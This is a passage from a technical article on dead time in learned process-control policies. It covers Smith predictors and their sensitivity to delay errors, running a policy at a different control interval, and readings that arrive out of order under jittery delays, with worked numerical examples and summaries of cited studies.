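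A plant can check the agent's settings before they affect the valve. McClement and colleagues point out that engineers can apply established stability criteria to an agent that outputs PI settings, which is much harder with a network that moves the valve itself. If engineers at the concentrator judged that the sump loop's dead time could never exceed 15 seconds, the limit on r·θ would rule out any Kc above about 0.14 with an integral time equal to the time constant. A program in the DCS could then reject settings that exceed this limit without knowing the exact dead time.

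## Adding a delay predictor to a policy trained without delay

A tuning agent has to infer a loop's dead time from its response. If engineers already know the dead time, they can instead compensate for it with a Smith predictor, which O. J. M. Smith published in 1957. The predictor runs a process model beside the plant, which lets a policy trained without delay control a process that has one, with no retraining. The delay in the model has to be nearly right, however. In the small numerical example with a gain of 8, an error of one control step makes the loop unstable.

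### How the predictor works

The predictor runs two copies of the process model, one without dead time and one with it. At each control step:

1. The copy without dead time calculates y₀, the value the process would have now if it responded at once.
2. The copy with dead time calculates yₙ, the value the sensor should show now.
3. The predictor subtracts yₙ from the measurement y. The difference contains disturbances and any error in the model.
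4. It adds this difference to y₀ and passes the result, y − yₙ + y₀, to the policy in place of the measurement.
5. The policy chooses a command, which goes to the valve and to both copies of the model.

If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the process, yₙ equals y and the policy receives y₀. The feedback loop then consists of the policy and a process without delay. The real process follows the same path, later by the dead time θ. In the notation of transfer functions, with K for the controller and G for the process without its delay, the response to the setpoint is

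KG/(1 + KG) · exp(−θs)

The denominator decides whether the loop is stable, and the delay no longer appears in it.

In the example with G = 8 and true and modelled delays of two steps, the value the controller receives shrinks by 90% a step, as it did without delay. The measured deviation goes 1, 0.9, 0.81, −0.07, −0.14 and then fades by only 10% a step. The predictor treats the original disturbance as permanent, although the process was already recovering from it, so the controller overcorrects, and the overcorrection fades at the process's own speed.

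### A model that is one step out

Suppose the true delay is three steps and the model still has two. Solutions of the form z^k now have to satisfy

z⁴ − 0.1z³ − 0.8z + 0.8 = 0

The largest roots have an absolute value of about 1.09, so the loop oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 9% per step. The first few steps show why. The controller responds to a deviation of 1 with a command of −8, which is enough to correct it. At step 3 the delayed model already includes the effect of that command and gives −0.8, but the measurement is still 0.73 because the command has not reached the process. The predictor adds the whole gap to its estimate as if it were a new disturbance, and the controller issues another −6.4.

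With the same error, the predicting formula in the first section made the swing grow by only 2.6% a step. That formula starts from the latest measurement, so it multiplies the gap by 0.81, the fraction of a deviation that remains after two steps, while the Smith predictor applies the full gap.

The next table gives the largest stable gain for each true delay, with a predictor that always assumes two steps.

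| True delay (steps) | Largest stable gain, no predictor | Largest stable gain, predictor set to two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 19 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

A Smith predictor still helps when the true delay is longer than the modelled one, though much less than when the two match. When the true delay is shorter, the loop performs worse with the predictor than without it, so overestimating the delay is not a safe choice. Engineers can overlook this risk because a shorter delay does not harm an ordinary controller.

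Grimholt and Skogestad (2018), in *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, found the same pattern with a PI controller inside the predictor. Their process had a dead time and a time constant of 1 each. After tight tuning, the loop was unstable when the true dead time lay between 0.34 and 0.55, between 1.48 and 1.85, or above 2.38. It was stable between these bands, whereas a plain PI controller becomes unstable only when the dead time grows. If the nominal dead time and time constant were both 60 seconds, the loop would be unstable at a true dead time of 100 seconds but stable at 120, so a test at only one or two delays would be misleading.

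Published comparisons often favor the Smith predictor. In a worked example by MathWorks, it responds much faster than a PI controller and does not overshoot, but its model matches the process exactly. Grimholt and Skogestad compared controllers tuned to the same level of robustness and measured the accumulated error after disturbances. Compared with a PI controller, the predictor did 11% better on a process that is pure dead time. When the dead time and time constant were equal, it did 23% better, but a PID controller did 27% better. When the time constant was 20 times the dead time, the predictor did 8% worse than the PI controller, and the PID controller did 35% better. They recommend a well-tuned PI or PID controller instead of the Smith predictor.

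That advice concerns linear controllers. A learned policy may be used for other reasons, such as coordinating several valves or minimizing a cost, and then the alternative to a predictor is retraining.

### A valve policy with a predictor added at deployment

Wafi (2026) tested the combination on the flow process from Siraskar's valve study, which has a time constant of 156 seconds and a sticking valve. The simulations come from the earlier conference paper by Wafi and colleagues, and the 2026 paper adds a more careful analysis. The policy is a DDPG actor with the same three inputs as Siraskar's, but it trained only on the stable process without delay. The reward is again the reciprocal of the error, with a ceiling of 10 once the error falls to 0.1. (The conference paper prints 0.1 in place of 10, which would punish accurate control and is probably a misprint.)

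At deployment the policy's weights and the predictor's delay stay fixed. The predictor supplies the corrected flow, which is used to calculate the error and its integral. The experiments used delays of 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 150 and 300 seconds and compared the policy with a PID controller and a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which is calculated from a linear model to minimize a quadratic cost. They also included a second process, made by reversing the sign of the first one's pole. This process is unstable, so with the valve held still, any deviation grows by a factor of 2.7 every 156 seconds.

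| Test | Delays shown (s) | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable process, with predictor | 10, 25, 100, 150 | Similar tracking at every delay |
| Stable process, no predictor | 10, 25, 100, 300 | Policy works below about 20 s and worsens beyond that; classical controllers diverge at 300 s |
| Unstable process, no predictor | 0, 5, 10, 25 | Policy does worse at 10 s than on the stable process |

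The published plots do not include the most ordinary case, a stable process with a predictor. Neither paper reports a run in which the predictor's delay or process model was deliberately wrong. The results therefore show how much a predictor can help when its delay and process model are correct, but they do not test the one-step question from the example on a learned policy.

The successful runs on the unstable process also need caution, because they probably relied on conditions that a plant does not offer. A command moves the process and the model by the same amount, so the controller cannot reduce a difference between the two, and on an unstable process that difference grows by itself. The plots cover 2,000 time units, presumably seconds, in which any initial difference would grow about 350,000-fold, so a mismatch of 0.001 would become 350. Valve friction alone would have created such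 a difference if the model had received the command instead of the valve's actual position. The runs therefore probably had no disturbances, and the model probably received the actual position.

Hajdu and Insperger (2014) show in *Demonstration of the sensitivity of the Smith predictor to parameter uncertainties* that, even when the predictor's model is exact, the natural modes of the process remain modes of the controlled loop, so an unstable process stays unstable. They also show that for an undamped oscillator, the slightest overestimate of stiffness destabilizes almost every controller that worked with the exact model. A little damping removes this extreme sensitivity, but the range of usable gains still shrinks sharply as the overestimate goes from 10% to 12%. In their examples, errors in the delay mattered less than errors in the stiffness. Most temperatures and levels in a plant do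 not oscillate by themselves, so for them errors in the delay are usually the greater concern.

### How large an error the theory allows

Wafi derives how the loop behaves when the process and the model differ. The policy then controls the delay-free model plus an error term, and the loop remains stable if the error, after passing around the loop, always returns smaller than it started. When only the delay is wrong, by Δ, the condition is

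|Φ₀(jω)| · 2|sin(ωΔ/2)| < 1 at every frequency ω

where Φ₀ is the delay-free loop's response to its setpoint. Suppose this response is a first-order lag with time constant λ. A simpler version of the condition then reduces to |Δ| < λ, so a loop built to settle with a time constant of 20 seconds is safe for any delay error below 20 seconds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and larger errors may also be harmless.

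Without a predictor, the same loop is stable up to a total delay of 1.57λ. With a predictor, the loop can handle a delay of any length, but it tolerates a delay error only about as large as the total delay it could handle without one. Applied to the discrete example, the condition requires a gain below 6.3 for a one-step error in either direction, close to the exact limits of 6.5 and 6.8 in the table.

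This gives a rough idea of how accurate the modelled delay must be for the valve policy. If the 20 seconds of delay that the policy tolerated without a predictor were its stability limit, and if it behaved like such a first-order loop, λ would be about 13 seconds. With a dead time of 150 seconds, the modelled delay would then have to be right to within about 9%. Where the dead time comes from flow through a pipe, an 8% fall in flow is enough to lengthen it by that much.

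The formal guarantee covers only linear controllers, or a neural policy linearized near an operating point, and does not account for valve friction. It also requires a stable process, which excludes the unstable process in the predictor runs. Wafi states this limit explicitly.

A separate condition covers a nonlinear policy directly, but only without a predictor and without an integral input. For a first-order process, it requires a loop gain below one. A signal then shrinks each time it goes around the loop, so no delay can destabilize the loop. In the example, this would limit G to 1, while the best gain without delay is 9. The 2026 paper corrects the conference paper, which had presented the condition as a result for a predictor with the wrong delay.

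The earlier analysis also examined a few cases where the model didn't match the process, using a simpler approximation of the delay. The loop stayed stable when the model had the correct delay but responded more slowly than the process, and became unstable when the dynamics were correct but the modelled delay was far too short. Wafi now warns that such approximations of the delay can give the wrong stability limit.

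Both papers report the ν-gap, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how differently two processes behave under feedback. If a linear controller stabilizes one process with a stability margin larger than the gap, it also stabilizes the other. The gaps below are relative to the stable process without delay.

| Delay (s) | Stable process | Unstable process |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1120 | 0.4904 |
| 10 | 0.2069 | 0.4904 |
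| 25 | 0.4181 | 0.5251 |
| 50 | 0.6254 | 0.7345 |
| 100 | 0.8133 | 0.9116 |
| 150 | 0.8913 | 0.9699 |
| 300 | 0.9648 | 0.9999 |

The conference paper compared these gaps with a threshold of 0.7917, which the gap for the stable process crosses at a delay between 50 and 100 seconds. But without the predictor, the policy struggled at delays beyond 20 seconds, where the gap is less than 0.42. The threshold applies to the best possible linear controller, not this policy, and the 2026 paper no longer treats it as a guarantee.

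### Predicting the delay or training on it

During operation, a predictor needs a process model and the current delay. Delay randomization needs a simulator and a range containing every delay that will occur, but it does not require knowing the current delay. Both depend on a model, but model errors can average out in training over many simulated processes, while a predictor uses one model with one delay and passes its errors directly to the policy.

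A drifting delay is harder on a predictor than on a randomized policy. The randomized policy has no parameter that goes out of date while the delay stays within its training range, just as the gain of 3.3 in the first section was stable from zero to five steps. A predictor's delay has to be updated as the real delay drifts. Wafi describes a way to estimate the delay from recorded data by adjusting the modelled delay until the model's output matches the measured one. The estimate converges if it starts near the true delay, the rest of the model is exact, and the valve moved enough during the recording. The simulations did not use this method, and Wafi does not claim that a loop would remain stable while the estimate changes. *Delay-adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems with Approximate Neural Operator Predictors* (2025) addresses adaptation directly but leaves to future work delays that are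 noisy and unknown, or that depend on the state of the process. Dead time in a pipe depends on the state when the controller itself changes the flow.

The predictor is easier to adapt when the control system changes. If a plant moves its policy to a remote server and adds two seconds of latency, engineers change one number in the predictor, the delay. A policy trained on randomized delays needs retraining only if the new total delay is outside its training range. A policy with an augmented state of fixed length needs retraining for the new delay.

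Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Decoupled Delay Compensation*, argue for leaving the policy unchanged because many controllers are expensive to train, old or proprietary, so users cannot modify them. Their estimator is for groups of cooperating agents whose messages arrive late. A recurrent network learns from delay-free data how the other agents move, and a Kalman filter, which weighs a prediction against each new measurement, brings every late message up to the present. They report that the estimator improved results in six simulated tasks, most of all in those that are unstable or need close coordination. The method assumes that messages carry time stamps and arrive in order, and that the policy acts at a fixed rate. The time stamps show how old a message is, but not how long a process takes to respond to a valve.

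Adding a predictor therefore makes most sense when the delay is long, steady and measurable. Siraskar's policy was much easier to train without dead time, so leaving the delay out of training can save a lot of work. Liotet notes that if the process has no randomness and the model is perfect, a policy that acts on the predicted state performs as well as it would without delay. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, an agent that predicted the current state beat the alternatives, including one with an augmented state, in 39 of 42 experiments. It used a learned one-step model except in tasks with images as input, where the simulator made the predictions. The tasks were mazes, games and simple simulated machines with a known delay, so they provide little evidence of how well the method tolerates an error in the assumed delay.

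Training on delays makes more sense than adding a predictor when the delay changes and cannot be measured. The simulator can also include valve friction, noise and wrong process gains, so the policy learns to allow for all of these together. A predictor corrects only what its model contains. Alves Neto also warns that prediction errors can accumulate, and rates the effort of implementing predictors as high. However, randomization makes the policy cautious even at the delay the plant has most of the time.

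The table for the example suggests combining them. With a gain of 5 and a predictor set to two steps, the loop is stable at every true delay from zero to four steps, while the same gain without a predictor is unstable at three. Training the policy with the predictor in the loop and a random error in the modelled delay would favour such a gain, whereas training without delay would lead to a gain of 9. *Predictor-Based Output-Feedback Control of Linear Systems with Time-Varying Input and Measurement Delays* (2026) similarly finds that a neural approximation of the predictor keeps the loop stable if it is accurate enough for the particular process, controller gains and range of delays.

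Two recent studies train prediction and policy together. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* learns a predictor and a policy jointly from recorded data without delays, and reports better results on simulated robots than methods that add past actions to the input. The paper describes joint training as essential, which counts against attaching a predictor to a finished policy. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, trained on delays from 0 to 20 steps and then changed the distribution of delays. Their learned filter did much better when the delays became shorter and stayed reliable when they moved towards the long end of the range. A competing method with an augmented state of fixed size could not run on delays longer than those in training.

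Neither study involves a plant, a sticking valve or a dead time that timestamps don't capture. Engineers can at least test the predictor with an existing policy before relying on it. They can simulate the loop with true delays shorter and longer than the modelled one, in steps small enough to catch the separate ranges of delay where Grimholt and Skogestad found the loop unstable.

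## Running a policy at a different control interval

A policy acts once per control step, but the process it controls changes in continuous time. Because every step lasts equally long during training, the data don't show whether an effect depends on the number of steps or on elapsed time. If engineers then run the same network more or less often, it acts on the process at a different speed, even if every delay in the loop stays the same.

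### Steps and seconds

Suppose a policy is trained at a control interval of 5 seconds on a process with a dead time of 30 seconds. The table shows what changes if the plant runs the policy every second or every 15 seconds.

| Quantity | Every 1 s | Every 5 s (training) | Every 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve speed if each action opens the valve by 1 point | 1 point/s | 0.2 points/s | 0.07 points/s |
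| Change between readings when the temperature rises by 0.1°C a second | 0.1°C | 0.5°C | 1.5°C |
| Time covered by the last ten actions | 10 s | 50 s | 150 s |
| Actions still on their way during the dead time | 30 | 6 | 2 |
| Average lag from holding each action | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 7.5 s |

The first row concerns policies that output a change of valve position, as the policy on Takami and colleagues' tank rig did. Such a policy moves the valve five times as fast when the interval falls from 5 seconds to 1. To see what this does to a loop, take a process with a gain of 1, a time constant of 60 seconds and the 30-second dead time. Every 5 seconds, the policy changes the valve by

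Δu = −[y(k) − y(k−1)] − y(k)/12

where y is the deviation from the setpoint. This is a PI controller with a gain of 1 and an integral time of 60 seconds, which is the SIMC tuning for this process. At a 1-second interval, the first term has the same total effect as before, because successive differences add up to the same sum however finely time is divided. The second term acts five times as often, so the integral time falls to 12 seconds. The loop gain is then about 1.6 times the largest stable value, and the oscillation grows. At 15 seconds the integral time becomes 180 seconds. The loop is stable, but after a disturbance it accumulates three times as much error.

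A policy that outputs a valve position can have a similar problem through its inputs. Siraskar's valve policy, for example, received the integral of the error. If a program calculates that integral by summing the errors without multiplying by the interval, the sum grows five times as fast at a 1-second interval as at a 5-second interval.

Many policies estimate how fast a measurement is changing from the difference between two readings. A policy trained at 5-second intervals treats a change of 0.1°C as a slow drift, but at 1-second intervals the same change means a rise five times as fast. If the policy extrapolates by adding four times the latest difference, it predicts 20 seconds ahead at the training interval, 4 seconds ahead at 1 second, and 60 seconds ahead at 15 seconds. Shorter intervals also make the difference more sensitive to noise. With a random error of 0.1°C in each reading,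 the difference has an error of about 0.14°C. If the temperature is rising at 0.1°C per second, that error is small next to the 0.5°C change over 5 seconds but larger than the 0.1°C change over 1 second. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists the same loss of signal relative to noise among the problems of fitting a process model to data sampled too fast.

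A policy can also run faster than the DCS reads its sensors. If the policy acts every second and the DCS scans every 5 seconds, the difference between consecutive readings is zero four times in a row and then covers five seconds of change.

The window of past actions in an augmented state also has a fixed number of places. At the training interval, ten actions cover 50 seconds, including the six actions that have not yet affected the measurement. At 1 second they cover only 10 seconds, so 20 of the 30 pending actions are missing from the input. The network has also learned that actions more than six places back have already taken effect, but at this interval they are still pending. At 15 seconds only two actions are pending, but the network still treats the latest six as pending, so it counts the effects of four actions twice and corrects too little.

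The last row of the table applies to every policy. Lengthening the control interval from 5 to 15 seconds raises the total dead time from 32.5 to 37.5 seconds, which lowers the gain limit of a PI controller with an integral time of 60 seconds by 13%. An interval of one minute would lower it by about 46%. The half-interval rule becomes optimistic when the interval is long compared with the time constant, as the tripled interval in the small numerical example showed.

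A shorter interval reduces the lag in the loop, which usually helps a policy that outputs a position and receives only current measurements. For other policies, errors in valve speed, trend and memory can outweigh this benefit.

### Policies tested away from their training interval

The clearest tests of running a policy at a different control interval use pole-balancing and robot-movement tasks. The closest example in process control is Yokogawa and DOCOMO's tank rig, but it is unclear whether the same policy ran at every interval.

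*A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) compares two methods on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. BE-PI uses the ordinary discrete-time equations of reinforcement learning, and PhiBE-PI treats time as continuous. Both learned from the same recorded data, with readings 0.1215 seconds apart. Each policy then ran at the training interval and at intervals 10, 20, 50 and 100 times shorter, from 45 starting positions and across 30 training seeds.

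At the training interval, BE-PI kept the pole up for 5.37 seconds on average and PhiBE-PI for 1.23, out of a possible 12.15. At every shorter interval, PhiBE-PI had the higher reward, the smaller angle, the longer survival and the lower failure rate. BE-PI performed best at the interval it was trained on, which fits the assumption in its training that each push would last 0.1215 seconds.

In *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026), two policies learned from coarsely sampled data both failed to keep their balance when they acted at the interval used to collect the data. The policy trained with the continuous-time method succeeded in every test when it acted every 0.02 seconds, with an average angle of 0.0518 radians (about 3 degrees). At 0.002 seconds, the average angle halved. The policy trained with standard Q-learning still failed after about 1.3 seconds at these shorter intervals.

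The two papers develop the same family of methods, so they are not independent evidence. Their task also favours short intervals, because a falling pole gets harder to save the longer the controller waits. A distillation column with a 30-minute time constant would gain little from acting every second instead of every ten seconds.

Retraining a controller at a longer interval removes the mismatch, but its performance can still drop. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) trained several controllers to decide every 32 milliseconds, then retrained them to decide every 128 milliseconds. Its own method, FAOC, kept most of its performance, and the other controllers lost more. The paper also notes that deciding less often has the advantage of dividing credit for each result among fewer decisions.

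### Why training at a very short interval fails

When the plant's control interval is shorter than the simulator's, retraining at the shorter interval makes learning harder for one large class of algorithms. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that Q-learning breaks down as the interval shrinks towards zero.

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. DDPG, the algorithm behind Siraskar's valve policy, has a critic that does the same. If an action lasts only a moment, it hardly changes the total. Tallec and colleagues show that

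Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

where V(s) is the value of the state under the policy and δt is the interval. The part that depends on the action shrinks in proportion to the interval and vanishes in the limit. Suppose a wrong valve position costs 0.5 units of reward when held for 5 seconds, and 0.1 when held for 1. A critic with an error of 0.2 can still rank the two positions at 5 seconds, but not at 1.

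Deep Advantage Updating (DAU), which builds on a 1994 proposal by Baird, learns V and the advantage, (Q − V)/δt, as separate functions. Dividing by the control interval δt keeps the difference between actions at a usable size. The learning rates also have to shrink in proportion to the interval. If they shrink more slowly, the network's weights can diverge within a short stretch of simulated time, and if they shrink faster, the weights stay at their initial values.

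Tallec and colleagues compared DAU with DDPG on simulated pendulums and walking robots, averaging over five runs. The intervals ranged from 0.01 down to 0.0005 seconds on the pendulum and from 0.05 down to 0.002 seconds on two of the robots. They adjusted DDPG's discount factor to the interval, so its problems do not come from a planning horizon that shrinks with the interval. As the interval shrank, DDPG got worse on those two robots and more erratic on the pendulum. DAU was fairly steady on the pendulum and two of the three robots. On the third, they could not clearly show that its performance was independent of the interval, and on CartPole noise made the results hard to interpret.

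This problem arises during training, so it does not occur when a policy trained at a 5-second interval is run at a 1-second interval. It would occur if an engineer retrained a DDPG policy at the scan rate of a fast DCS.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards of whole trial runs, have a related weakness. Park, Kim and Kim (2021) proved in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* that in an environment with random disturbances, the variance of the learning signal is at least proportional to 1/δt. Shortening the interval from 5 seconds to 1 raises this minimum fivefold.

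Exploration also suffers. During training, algorithms add random changes to the actions to find better ones. If each change is independent of the last, they cancel out when the steps are short, and the process barely moves. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński (2021), in *ACERAC*, add that independent noise makes machines shake and can damage them. They let the noise drift instead:

ξ(t) = α·ξ(t−1) + √(1 − α²)·ε(t)

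where ε is fresh noise and α sets how much of the previous value remains. With α = 0.9, the average squared jump from one step to the next is a tenth of what it is with independent noise. Their algorithm beat four others in most of their tests on simulated walking robots. They also describe how far benchmarks are from real machines: the usual ones run at 20 to 60 actions a second, while controllers on real robots run at 200 to 500. In process control the gap often runs the other way, since a policy may act far less often than the DCS scans.

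Retraining at a new interval also requires a new discount factor, γ, which sets how far ahead the policy plans. A factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, which is 500 seconds at a 5-second interval but 100 seconds at a 1-second interval. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) keeps the horizon fixed in physical time by setting 1/(1 − γ) equal to the horizon divided by the interval. Keeping a 500-second horizon at a 1-second interval therefore requires γ = 0.998. The horizon then contains 500 actions instead of 100, which makes credit assignment harder.

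### Learning from data recorded at several rates

A policy trained on plant records may have to combine data from units that log every second with data from units that log every minute. *Offline Reinforcement Learning at Multiple Frequencies* (Burns, Yu and colleagues, 2022) found that simply pooling such data can produce a worse policy than training on data from one rate. On a pendulum task with data sampled every 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 seconds, adding the two faster sets reduced performance at 0.02 seconds.

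They trace the loss to each update carrying the value of a reward back by only one step. Data at 0.005 seconds therefore needs four times as many updates as data at 0.02 seconds to cover the same stretch of time, and the network receives conflicting targets for similar states until the values that spread more slowly catch up. Their fix, adaptive N-step returns, moves values back by the same amount of time in every update, which takes one step at 0.02 seconds, two at 0.01 and four at 0.005.

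The table gives results for the longest and shortest interval in each task, averaged over five training seeds. The door and kitchen tasks use simulated robot arms, and their intervals are in simulator frames. Scores are the paper's normalized measures, and higher is better.

| Task | Interval | Simple mixing | Adaptive returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.02 s | 64.8 | 91.1 |
| Pendulum | 0.005 s | 37.5 | 62.0 |
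| Opening a door | 10 frames | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| Opening a door | 1 frame | 5.7 | 87.5 |
| Kitchen tasks | 40 frames | 20.2 | 34.6 |
| Kitchen tasks | 30 frames | 9.3 | 19.9 |

The largest gain is on the door task at the shortest interval, where simple mixing had almost completely failed. At the longest interval on the same task, the fix lowered performance by about ten points. Burns and colleagues tested each policy only at intervals that were in its training data, so the results don't show whether it would work at intervals in between. The method requires each recording to have a known, constant interval.

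### How slowly a controller may act

Before changing the control interval, an engineer would like to know the longest safe one. Römer, Brunke and colleagues (2024) calculate this in *Is Data All That Matters?* for a controller based on a learned model. They fit the model with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Because the model describes continuous time, it doesn't have to be relearned for each interval, as a discrete-time model does. In the small numerical example, the coefficient is 0.9 for a full step but about 0.98 for a fifth of that step.

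The analysis treats the held action as a delay that grows from zero to the full control interval, then drops back to zero at the next action. This gives conditions under which the loop is stable for every process the uncertain model allows. A computer search finds the longest interval that meets these conditions, and the inverse of that interval is the minimum control frequency.

The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with a mass of 0.1 kilograms. Once there were enough data to stabilize the drone, more data reduced the minimum control frequency by up to two thirds. Raising the control frequency from 18 to 24 actions a second halved the data needed, from 800 points to 400, for the same control cost. With 350 data points, going from 14 to 18 actions a second cut the control cost by 42%.

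The stability guarantee covers every interval up to the maximum, including one that changes while the controller is running. This is partly because the controller multiplies the current state by fixed gains, so it has no increments, differences or window tied to the length of a step. But the guarantee applies to a linear approximation of the drone, which contains the true dynamics with a probability of about 94%, and it assumes exact state measurements and no dead time. It doesn't extend to a neural policy. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case of a neural network that acts at irregular intervals.

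### Keeping the trained interval

The simplest remedy is to run the policy at its training interval. If the DCS scans every second and the policy was trained at 5-second intervals, the program runs the policy on every fifth scan, and the DCS holds the valve command in between. The buffers of past readings and actions must also advance only on those scans. The loop keeps the 2.5 seconds of average lag from training but misses any improvement a faster policy might have brought.

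The held command moves the valve in steps. Ramping it from one value to the next over the 5 seconds is gentler on the equipment, but adds another 2.5 seconds of average delay that the policy did not have in training.

This remedy works only if the plant's control system takes readings at least as often as the simulator did. If the policy was trained at 1-second intervals and the DCS scans every 5 seconds, the readings the policy needs between scans don't exist, and it must be retrained or have its inputs and outputs changed.

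Reading a fast signal less often can also cause aliasing, in which a wave too fast for the sampling rate appears in the readings as a slower one that does not exist. Readings every 5 seconds can represent only waves with a period longer than 10 seconds. Suppose a pump makes a pressure pulse every 6 seconds. Each reading then comes five sixths of a cycle after the last, so the readings trace a wave with a period of 30 seconds. The policy moves the valve to counteract this false wave, which puts a real 30-second oscillation into the process.

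The DCS has to filter the signal before it discards readings, because afterwards the false wave can't be distinguished from a real one. Averaging the five 1-second readings since the last action reduces the 6-second pulse to a fifth of its size and delays the measurement by about 2 seconds. This delay is small next to a 30-second dead time but large in a flow loop, so the training simulator should include the same filter. If the DCS scans only every 5 seconds, the filter has to be in the transmitter, the device that sends the sensor's signal.

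### Making the policy independent of the interval

A policy can output a rate of change instead of a change per step, and the program then multiplies that rate by the control interval. A rate of 0.2 points a second moves the valve by 1 point over 5 seconds or by 0.2 points over 1 second. In the policy's inputs, differences between readings should be divided by the elapsed time, and errors should be multiplied by it before they are added to an integral. Correcting only the output of the PI-like policy above would restore its integral action at 1 second but leave its gain at a fifth of the intended value.

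*ODE Policy* (2026) applies this idea to robots. Its network outputs the rate at which the action should change, and numerical integration turns that into a path. The policy was trained at 20 actions a second and succeeded in 94.8% of trials at that rate. Without retraining, it succeeded in 93.3% at 40 actions a second and 92.5% at 80, and took as long to finish. The number of actions in each plan rose in proportion, to 16 and then 32, so each plan still covered 0.4 seconds. The test therefore shows that the policy can send commands more often, but provides little evidence about how it would perform if it received new measurements more often.

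Even when a policy uses rates, each entry in its window of past actions has to represent a fixed period of time. For example, the window can store the average command over each of the last ten 5-second periods, whatever the control interval. Recurrent networks need similar care, as Tallec and colleagues warn, because a shorter interval spreads the same events over more steps.

Another remedy is to give the policy the elapsed time as an input and train it over several intervals. The DCS clock provides the elapsed time exactly, whereas a policy usually has to infer a dead time. Nhu, Son and Lin (2025) apply this remedy to a learned model of the environment, which they use to plan actions, in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*. They report that models trained at a single interval often perform much worse at other observation rates. Training their model on a mixture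 of intervals does not require more data in total.

Giving a network the control interval as an input does not always help. Burns and colleagues included it on the pendulum task, but on the door task both their method and simple mixing did better without it. A network also has no basis for responding sensibly to an interval far outside its training range.

*Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) trained policies at irregular decision times and tested them at regular ones, with 12 seeds per task. Its continuous-time version of SAC scored highest on all four simulated robots, including 405 against 77 for ordinary SAC on the humanoid. Its continuous-time TD3 came second on three robots but scored below ordinary SAC and TD3 on the four-legged one. Ordinary algorithms can therefore learn poorly from mixed intervals, so training with randomized intervals may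 require a different algorithm.

The policy can also decide how long to hold each action. In *TARC* (2025), it outputs an action and the number of steps to hold it, and receives a small penalty for each new decision. The loop runs without feedback for as long as the action is held.

Park and colleagues avoid that weakness with safe action repetition, in which the policy outputs an action and a distance. The controller holds the action until the measured state is further than that distance from where it was when the policy chose the action, so an unexpected disturbance ends the hold early. Because the rule depends on the state and not on a number of steps, it works the same way at any interval. They trained it on eight simulated robots and pendulums at intervals from 0.0005 to 0.05 seconds. Its performance stayed mostly constant, while ordinary policy-gradient methods failed at the shortest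 intervals. It also made about 17.6 times fewer decisions than DAU there. It usually beat a method that fixes the holding time in advance, with the largest advantage when random forces pushed the robots.

Park and colleagues trained a new policy at each interval rather than testing one policy across intervals. Their rule also assumes that the measured state contains everything that matters, which isn't true of a process with dead time. After a valve move on the 30-second process, the temperature doesn't change for half a minute, so the rule reasonably holds the action. But if an earlier command then pushes the temperature out of the safe region, the policy will respond as if there were a new disturbance, unless its input also includes the commands that have not yet taken effect.

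## Policies for delays that vary from step to step

A policy can learn to work with a long delay if the delay is constant, because the augmented state then contains all the information it needs. With jitter, one reading may take a single control step to cross a network and the next may take four, so readings can arrive late, in bunches or out of order. Without time stamps, the policy also cannot determine how old its readings are. Variable delays in commands are harder to handle, because the policy must choose each command before the delay in reaching the valve can be measured.

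### Readings in the wrong order

In the table, readings take one to four steps to arrive. Rn is the reading taken at step n.

| Step | Arrives | Last reading to arrive | Its age | Reading that is exactly four steps old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R0 | R0 | 1 | none yet |
| 2 | nothing | R0 | 2 | none yet |
| 3 | nothing | R0 | 3 | none yet |
| 4 | R2 and R3 | R3 | 1 | R0 |
| 5 | R1 | R1 | 4 | R1 |
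| 6 | R5 | R5 | 1 | R2 |
| 7 | R4 | R4 | 3 | R3 |
| 8 | nothing | R4 | 4 | R4 |

Suppose the temperature rises by 0.1°C a step. If a policy always uses the last reading to arrive and estimates the trend from the difference between successive readings, its estimates are 0, 0, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0°C. Time stamps let the program discard R1 and R4 when they arrive late, which removes the false falls but not the jumps. If the program instead holds every reading until it is four steps old, the difference is 0.1°C at every step.

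Irregular delay can also destabilize a loop that is stable at every fixed delay in the same range. In the small numerical example, a gain of 3.8 is stable at any constant delay from one to four steps. But if the age of the reading in use repeats the pattern 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, the oscillation can grow by about 5% every seven steps, although the average age is only 3.1 steps. This pattern occurs when one fresh reading arrives, nothing newer follows for three steps, and the next three readings each take four steps. The fresh reading arrives just after the deviation peaks, so the controller acts on the peak value four times in a row and drives the process too far the other way. This pattern is deliberately bad, and random delays would seldom stay in step with the oscillation for long.

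### A row of actions for every possible delay

Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, deal with the unknown travel time of commands by having the policy prepare for all of them. A small program called the interaction layer runs next to the machine, while the policy can run far away. Each exchange works as follows:

1. At every control step, the layer reads the machine's state, stamps it with the time on its own clock and sends it to the policy, along with the actions waiting in its buffer.
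2. The policy computes a matrix of actions. Each row is for one possible round-trip delay. The later entries in a row are for the following steps, in case nothing newer arrives.
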